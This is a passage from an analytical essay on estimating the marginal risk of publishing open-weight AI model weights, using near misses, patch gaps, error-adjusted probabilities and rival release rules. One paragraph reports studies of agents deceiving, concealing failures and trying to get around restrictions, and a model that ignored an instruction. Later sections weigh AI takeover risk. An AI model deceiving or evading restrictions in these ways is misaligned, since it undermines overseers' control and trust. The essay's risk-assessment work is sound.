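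This works only if the police detect the plots. If they uncover half of them, it takes almost eight years instead of four. It also assumes that the extra danger comes from extra attempts. If a model instead made each plot five times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% without any change in the number of plots, so counting them would not reveal the increase. Investigators therefore need to record how far each plot got and what stopped it. If a plot failed because a model gave bad advice, the next model may give better advice. If a laboratory supplier refused the order, that defence will probably work again.

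Counting some of these events would require new reporting rules. After a series of failures in AI companies' own tests during 2026, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggested that Congress could require companies to report such incidents. Thallam attributes the failures to faulty test environments that old security standards would have prevented, not to models evading human control. Whatever the cause, reporting a near miss lets others learn from it before anyone is hurt. A similar rule could require DNA companies to report suspicious customers they turn away. Reporting should start well before a dangerous release, because the number of reports always jumps when reporting becomes compulsory, and an assessor could mistake that jump for the effect of the model.

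Near misses involving AI systems that disobey are already accumulating. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control on its own. In another case, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway. Nobody can calculate the probability of losing control from these reports, because the researchers were looking for bad behaviour and chose their own tests. Counting near misses on the same test for each new model would be more informative.

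### Patching speed and the gap between models

For hacking, the most useful thing to measure may be the patch gap, the time users take to install updates. Anthropic's Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, explain that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that some users have not yet fixed. The researchers consider these flaws in some ways more dangerous than secret ones, because an update shows attackers where the problem was.

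Suppose the number of unprotected computers halves every ten days after a security update appears. If attackers need 20 days to prepare, a quarter of the computers are still exposed when they start. If a model cuts their preparation to two days, 87% are still exposed. But if defenders also updated faster, so that the number halved every day, only a quarter would be exposed after two days. Both speeds can be measured before and after a release, and the changes directly indicate whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

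In a passage that Lambert quotes, staff at the research organisation Epoch AI describe using GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of a Firefox user who merely opened it. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and that several things have to go right before anyone is harmed. He is correct, but building such a page used to require a skilled person.

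Assessors can also track the delay between the release of closed models and of open models with similar abilities. The UK government's AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months later. The delay is roughly how long defenders can use a restricted model before criminals get something similar. If defenders need six months to find and fix the worst flaws and the delay is less than five, they are exposed for a month or more, and an assessor can work this out without waiting for an attack.

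### Predictions that can fail

Forecasts of rare harm would be easier to trust if their authors said what would prove them wrong. On 15 October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

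The nine predictions are more useful than a verdict of "disaster" or "fine". After an attack, readers can mark each one right or wrong, and nobody can pretend to have expected the opposite. The predictions also help before an attack, because a developer who disagrees with one about its own likely mistakes has a specific claim to answer.

But predictions about how the first catastrophic attack will happen can't be checked until it happens, and ten years without one would neither support nor refute them. They are also of little use for estimating marginal risk unless they separate what a release contributed from what attackers could have done without it. To check that contribution, an investigator would have to establish which model the attackers used and what else was available to them, and the use of open-weight models leaves few records.

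Assessors can also make predictions that can be checked sooner. On the assumptions in the plot table, an assessor who puts the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic at 0.3% expects about one serious plot in seven years, and should doubt that estimate if two occur in one year. An assessor who puts the risk at 1.5% expects three in four years, and should doubt that estimate if none occur in that time. If both record their predictions when the weights are released, along with what counts as a serious plot, the next four years will usually show which estimate is closer.

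Lambert and the people he quotes could do the same for hacking, and more quickly. They would need to agree on a threshold, such as an attack that closes hospitals across a whole country for more than a day, and each side would need to state how many such attacks it expects in the year after the release of a model like GLM-5.3. They would also need a baseline, since hackers were closing hospitals before they had open-weight models to help them. The fairest baseline is probably the rate in the years just before the release, adjusted for how fast it was already rising.

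## Deciding on release when the estimate is uncertain

In the last step of the 2024 framework, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues give no method for adjusting the estimate or the release decision to account for them. This gap is minor for thefts, because the assessor can correct a bad estimate with the next year's count. That isn't possible for a rare catastrophe, so a developer may have to act on an estimate that is badly wrong.

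### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose an assessment concludes that publishing a model's weights would add one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. Suppose too that there is a 5% chance that the assessment contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the release would really add 1%. The added risk is then

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

This is about one in 2,000, or 51 times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake, so refining the same analysis would hardly change the total. Even if the stated risk fell tenfold, the total would fall by less than 2%.

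Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to scientific estimates of rare disasters in general. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability rises to just over one in a million. The same correction would make no real difference to a stated risk of 10%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the safety of particle physics, though no human argument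 is anywhere near that reliable.

Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. In 1954 an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the four to eight its designers had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

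They also collect evidence on how often published research goes wrong. Under one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Tests of AI models are newer and less settled than medical statistics. The large corrections to Japan's hacking test of GLM-5.3 and to the analysis of Active Site's DNA task came quickly, but they make a 5% chance of a serious mistake look low.

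The chance of disaster if the analysis is wrong is harder to estimate, because a mistake doesn't always hide a danger. Before the American particle collider RHIC started up, physicists argued that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's 30 or so steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a flaw in the argument. When they corrected it, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion.

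An assessor should therefore give a reason for the second figure as well as the first. The 1% in the pandemic example has some support, since it is close to the rise of 1.2 percentage points that specialists forecast for AI that matches expert virologists.

Allowing for mistakes raises a tiny probability estimate, because the true probability cannot be below zero. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers, but the release cannot remove more risk than existed without it. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.3% without the release, and in half of the cases where the assessment is mistaken, the release would actually cut that chance by a tenth. The added risk is still 25 times the stated figure.

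Ord and colleagues' best remedy is a second, independent argument. If another analysis also gives a risk of one in 100,000 and also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the added risk falls to about 3.5 in 100,000. This calculation holds only if the two analyses' errors are independent. If both teams take their count of would-be attackers from the same survey, an error in the survey affects both analyses.

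### One release under four rules

Imagine that this model is ready for release. Publishing the weights would be worth $10 billion a year more to society than selling access to a closed version, and the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. (These figures are invented too.)

Under the simplest rule, the developer publishes if the benefit exceeds the expected loss. The stated risk gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. Including the possible mistake raises it to $5.1 billion, which is still less than the benefit. The best argument for this rule is that the developer has to choose something, and keeping the weights private has downsides too. *Big bang, low bar* observes that risk managers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is just one of the options.

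The rule's main weakness is that its result depends on inputs nobody can check. Under the rule, the developer should keep the weights private if the chance of a mistake is 10% instead of 5%, or if the average pandemic costs $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion. It is easy to misjudge the average by that much because a few enormous epidemics dominate it. The rule is also open to what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which someone describes a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. Ord and colleagues have a partial answer. There is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. An assessor who requires a specific route from the release to the harm will exclude most invented disasters.

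A regulator could instead limit the risk that a release may add, whatever its benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives examples from other industries. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a limit of one in 10,000 a year, the imaginary release would meet the limit on its stated risk but exceed it fivefold once the possible mistake is included. The best argument for a limit is fairness, because a limit stops a large benefit to some people from justifying any amount of danger to others.

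A limit is useful only if someone can check whether a release meets it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with hard guarantees against the worst failures. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because a model's inner workings come from training rather than piece-by-piece design. Developers also rarely state their limits as numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave 0% on this point to one company's policy, which mentioned "millions of deaths" but no probability.

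Choosing the number is also difficult. The nuclear limit applies to the risk of a single death, but a pandemic could kill millions of people. A limit scaled to that difference would be millions of times lower, and no assessor could show that a release met it.

A third approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Beyond the Binary* recommends publishing weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be reduced effectively, with more openness for models that have better evidence of safety. MIRI asked for a stricter rule in 2024. Putting the burden on the developer suits a decision that nobody can reverse, because waiting for evidence is itself valuable, and it makes the company that knows the model best pay for that evidence. The imaginary developer would probably have to wait even at its stated risk, because it has only one analysis of a very large harm.

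It is hard to decide how much evidence to require. A trial like Active Site's would cost little compared with a benefit of $10 billion a year, but it could not detect a change of one in 100,000. If regulators demand proof at that level, the rule amounts to a ban, but if they accept less, they have to judge probabilities again. The rule also has to apply to every developer, because, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, one company can publish, after little testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

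Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on the probabilities at all. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they extend their case against risk forecasts, arguing that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits lost through restrictions either, and that restrictions might make catastrophes more likely. They also argue that, in a liberal democracy, a government should not justify restrictions with a belief that its citizens can reasonably dispute. They want governments to build resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. For biological attacks, this includes screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which work whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed one or none.

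Suppose screening stops a third of the pandemics that would otherwise happen, and the yearly chance without screening or the release is 0.3%:

| | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Weights private | 0.300% | 0.200% |
| Weights public | 0.351% | 0.234% |

People are safer when the weights are published and orders are screened than when neither happens, which is the best argument for resilience. But they are safest when orders are screened and the weights stay private. The table gives a government a strong reason to pay for screening, but it gives the developer no reason to publish.

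Narayanan and Kapoor reply that withholding models cannot last and also does harm. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure and keeps outside researchers from studying it. In a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Yet they do not count open releases among the "no regret" policies that help whatever happens, and instead place them in a group that helps if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing the policies in that group cautiously and being ready to change course, which is difficult with open releases because nobody can take the weights back.

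The main weakness of the resilience rule is that a developer who publishes because society ought to be prepared may be relying on defences that others have not built. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and say the work needs many agencies and organisations to cooperate. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A government with a limited budget has to judge which attacks are likely before deciding which defences to fund.

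| Rule | Verdict on the stated risk | Verdict with a 5% chance of a mistake | What could change the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit against expected loss | Publish | Publish | A 10% chance of a mistake, or a costlier pandemic |
| Limit of one in 10,000 a year | Publish | Keep private | A second, independent analysis that agrees |
| Burden of proof on the developer | Keep private | Keep private | Evidence that the regulator finds credible |
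| Resilience | Publish and build defences | Publish and build defences | Signs that defences are falling behind |

A second analysis would do the most to narrow the disagreement. If it agreed with the original, the estimated added risk would fall to 3.5 in 100,000, well under the limit, and the developer would have better evidence to show a regulator. Even a developer who cares only about expected loss should want a second analysis, because it could expose the mistake before release. If it did, the expected loss from releasing the model would be $100 billion a year, ten times the benefit.

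### A catastrophe on each side

The benefit in this example is ordinary economic value. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt also counts a reduction in catastrophic risk as a benefit. The post estimates that publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 extra deaths a year, a yearly loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million. Greenblatt doubts that ordinary benefits could match this loss, because publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model in closed form.

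Greenblatt thinks the release is probably worth it anyway, because it reduces the risk of AI takeover. Researchers outside the AI companies could freely retrain the models and study their internal workings, and the public would see more clearly what AI can do, which might also make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. Greenblatt expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

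Greenblatt does not say how much the release would reduce these deaths, but a tiny reduction would be enough to make up for 100,000 deaths. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so open weights would only have to lower the expected share killed from 20% to 19.999%. This makes the argument hard to dismiss but also fragile, because an increase of the same size would double the harm. Greenblatt mentions ways that could happen, such as outsiders using the weights to make AI more capable, or competitors learning advanced training methods from them. MIRI's worry about careless smaller groups also suggests that release could increase the deaths. Nobody can measure an effect of one-thousandth of a percentage point, or even be sure of its direction.

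The same problem would arise in the $10 billion example. At $1 million a life, a change of one in 100,000 in the chance that everyone dies is worth about $82 billion, eight times the benefit of the release and 16 times its expected loss. The developer should publish the model if doing so lowers the chance of extinction by that much, and withhold it if doing so raises the chance by that much. An assessor who includes extinction risk should also give the result without it, so readers can see whether the decision depends on one guess about takeover.

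Greenblatt doesn't recommend campaigning for such releases, because the deaths are a serious harm and the benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt describes releasing such a model as "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company unless an impartial and legitimate third party makes the decision. But Greenblatt thinks that people who worry most about takeover should not campaign against these releases.

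Greenblatt expects releasing open weights to become harmful overall once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Releasing models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons would probably also be harmful overall. Greenblatt's post dates from 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was new, so anyone applying its conclusion to a later model should first check whether that model has any of these capabilities.

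One objection is that safety researchers could study a model without everyone else having it. Greenblatt concedes that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave researchers better access. Another objection is that the people who would die in a pandemic have not agreed to the tradeoff. Letting a third party decide, such as a representative citizens' assembly, would partly address this, but no such body decides on releases now. Greenblatt also proposes removing virology from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third, and screening DNA orders much better, which could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. If screening worked that well, release would cause fewer expected deaths and the argument for it would be stronger.

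A reader of the post compared the 100,000 deaths with the average toll of past epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average share of humanity each year that would equal about 2.4 million people today, so the release would raise the total by about 4%. The reader didn't know whether that was too high or too low. Epidemic deaths vary so much from year to year that nobody could detect a 4% rise.

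### Separating the story from the price

Greenblatt describes the route to disaster, estimates its probability and weighs it against the benefits in a single post. Many risk estimates combine these steps, but someone who has just written a vivid scenario may find it too easy to believe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

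An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, would run the process in rounds. In each round, it would commission a scenario, collect the underwriters' estimates for it and track real disasters. It would then update its overall estimate and publish the scenario and the new figures.

This is modelled on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. One year it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and it specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened, but the detail gives underwriters a specific event to price.

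Carpenter and colleagues show how relying on past events can lead an analyst to underestimate risk. Suppose an unprecedented disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An analyst who has only a one-in-four chance of thinking of it unprompted will underestimate that loss by $7.5 billion a year on average. Writing scenarios reduces this error, which for a rare catastrophe may be larger than any error in a laboratory trial.

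Separating the underwriters from the scenario writers should also prevent exaggeration, because underwriters can assign a very low probability to an alarming scenario. In the mathematical model, this works if their scepticism grows quickly enough as scenarios become more extreme. If the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, a false alarm can push the estimate past the threshold at which a regulator would stop a release. This happens most easily in the early rounds, when each scenario makes up more of the average. Carpenter and colleagues warn against applying the strictest rule merely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

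The precedent supports only part of the scheme, however. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimated how much an attack would cost, but the probability of an engineered pandemic is harder to estimate than its cost. Underwriters learn to price car accidents by checking their estimates against the claims that arrive every week. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for an imagined catastrophe could not be checked this way. They treat the underwriters' errors as random, so that they cancel out on average, but errors from a shared misconception would not. They also note that published scenarios might give attackers ideas.

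With a small change, the method could still improve a marginal-risk assessment. The agency could send the same scenario to two groups of underwriters and tell only one group that the model's weights are public. The difference between the two groups' answers would be an estimate of the marginal risk, made by people who did not write the scenario and have no stake in the release. It would help if each scenario identified the steps at which a different action would have prevented the disaster, as Carpenter and colleagues already recommend, so that the underwriters could see whether public weights affect any of those steps.

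### Green, yellow and red

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives developers a procedure they can follow now. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green-zone model poses broadly acceptable risk even after someone removes its safeguards or trains it for harm, so the developer can publish the weights with documentation and basic safety measures. A yellow-zone model poses risk that is tolerable only with extra protections. The developer can release it in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer online access while deciding about the weights. A red-zone model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber attacks, and the developer suspends its release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only measures outside the developer's control remain, such as better defences.

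To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed models of the same ability, because the developer will have no control after release. The approach borrows from several of the four rules. Red lines work like fixed limits, the yellow zone requires evidence before wider access, and the factor about withstanding harm concerns resilience.

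The yellow zone is the most useful part because it offers an option between publishing the weights and keeping them private. In the $10 billion example, publishing is worth $4.9 billion a year after subtracting the expected loss. If giving the weights only to approved laboratories preserved 60% of the benefit and a tenth of the added risk, it would be worth $5.5 billion a year, and the developer could still widen access later. If it preserved less than about 54% of the benefit, full publication would be worth more after subtracting the expected loss, though it would still exceed the limit of one in 10,000.

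The zones have no numerical boundaries, so two developers could put the same model in different ones. The imaginary model looks green based on its stated risk, but yellow or red when the possible mistake is taken into account. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the wider uncertainty about open weights, but they don't say whether a developer should place a model by its most likely risk or by a more pessimistic figure. For a rare catastrophe, that choice could determine which zone the model falls in.

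To guard against risk creep, Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in abilities has shifted the threshold for release. This is sound advice, but another of their recommendations undermines it. They also recommend that developers base the intensity of their checks on how a model compares with the best closed models, with lighter measures for models well below them. As the best models improve, a model that would once have needed the fullest testing eventually qualifies for the lightest.

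The result of a review also depends on how far back it goes, which Tse and colleagues do not specify. A developer that reviewed only its own releases would miss the risk that other developers had added.
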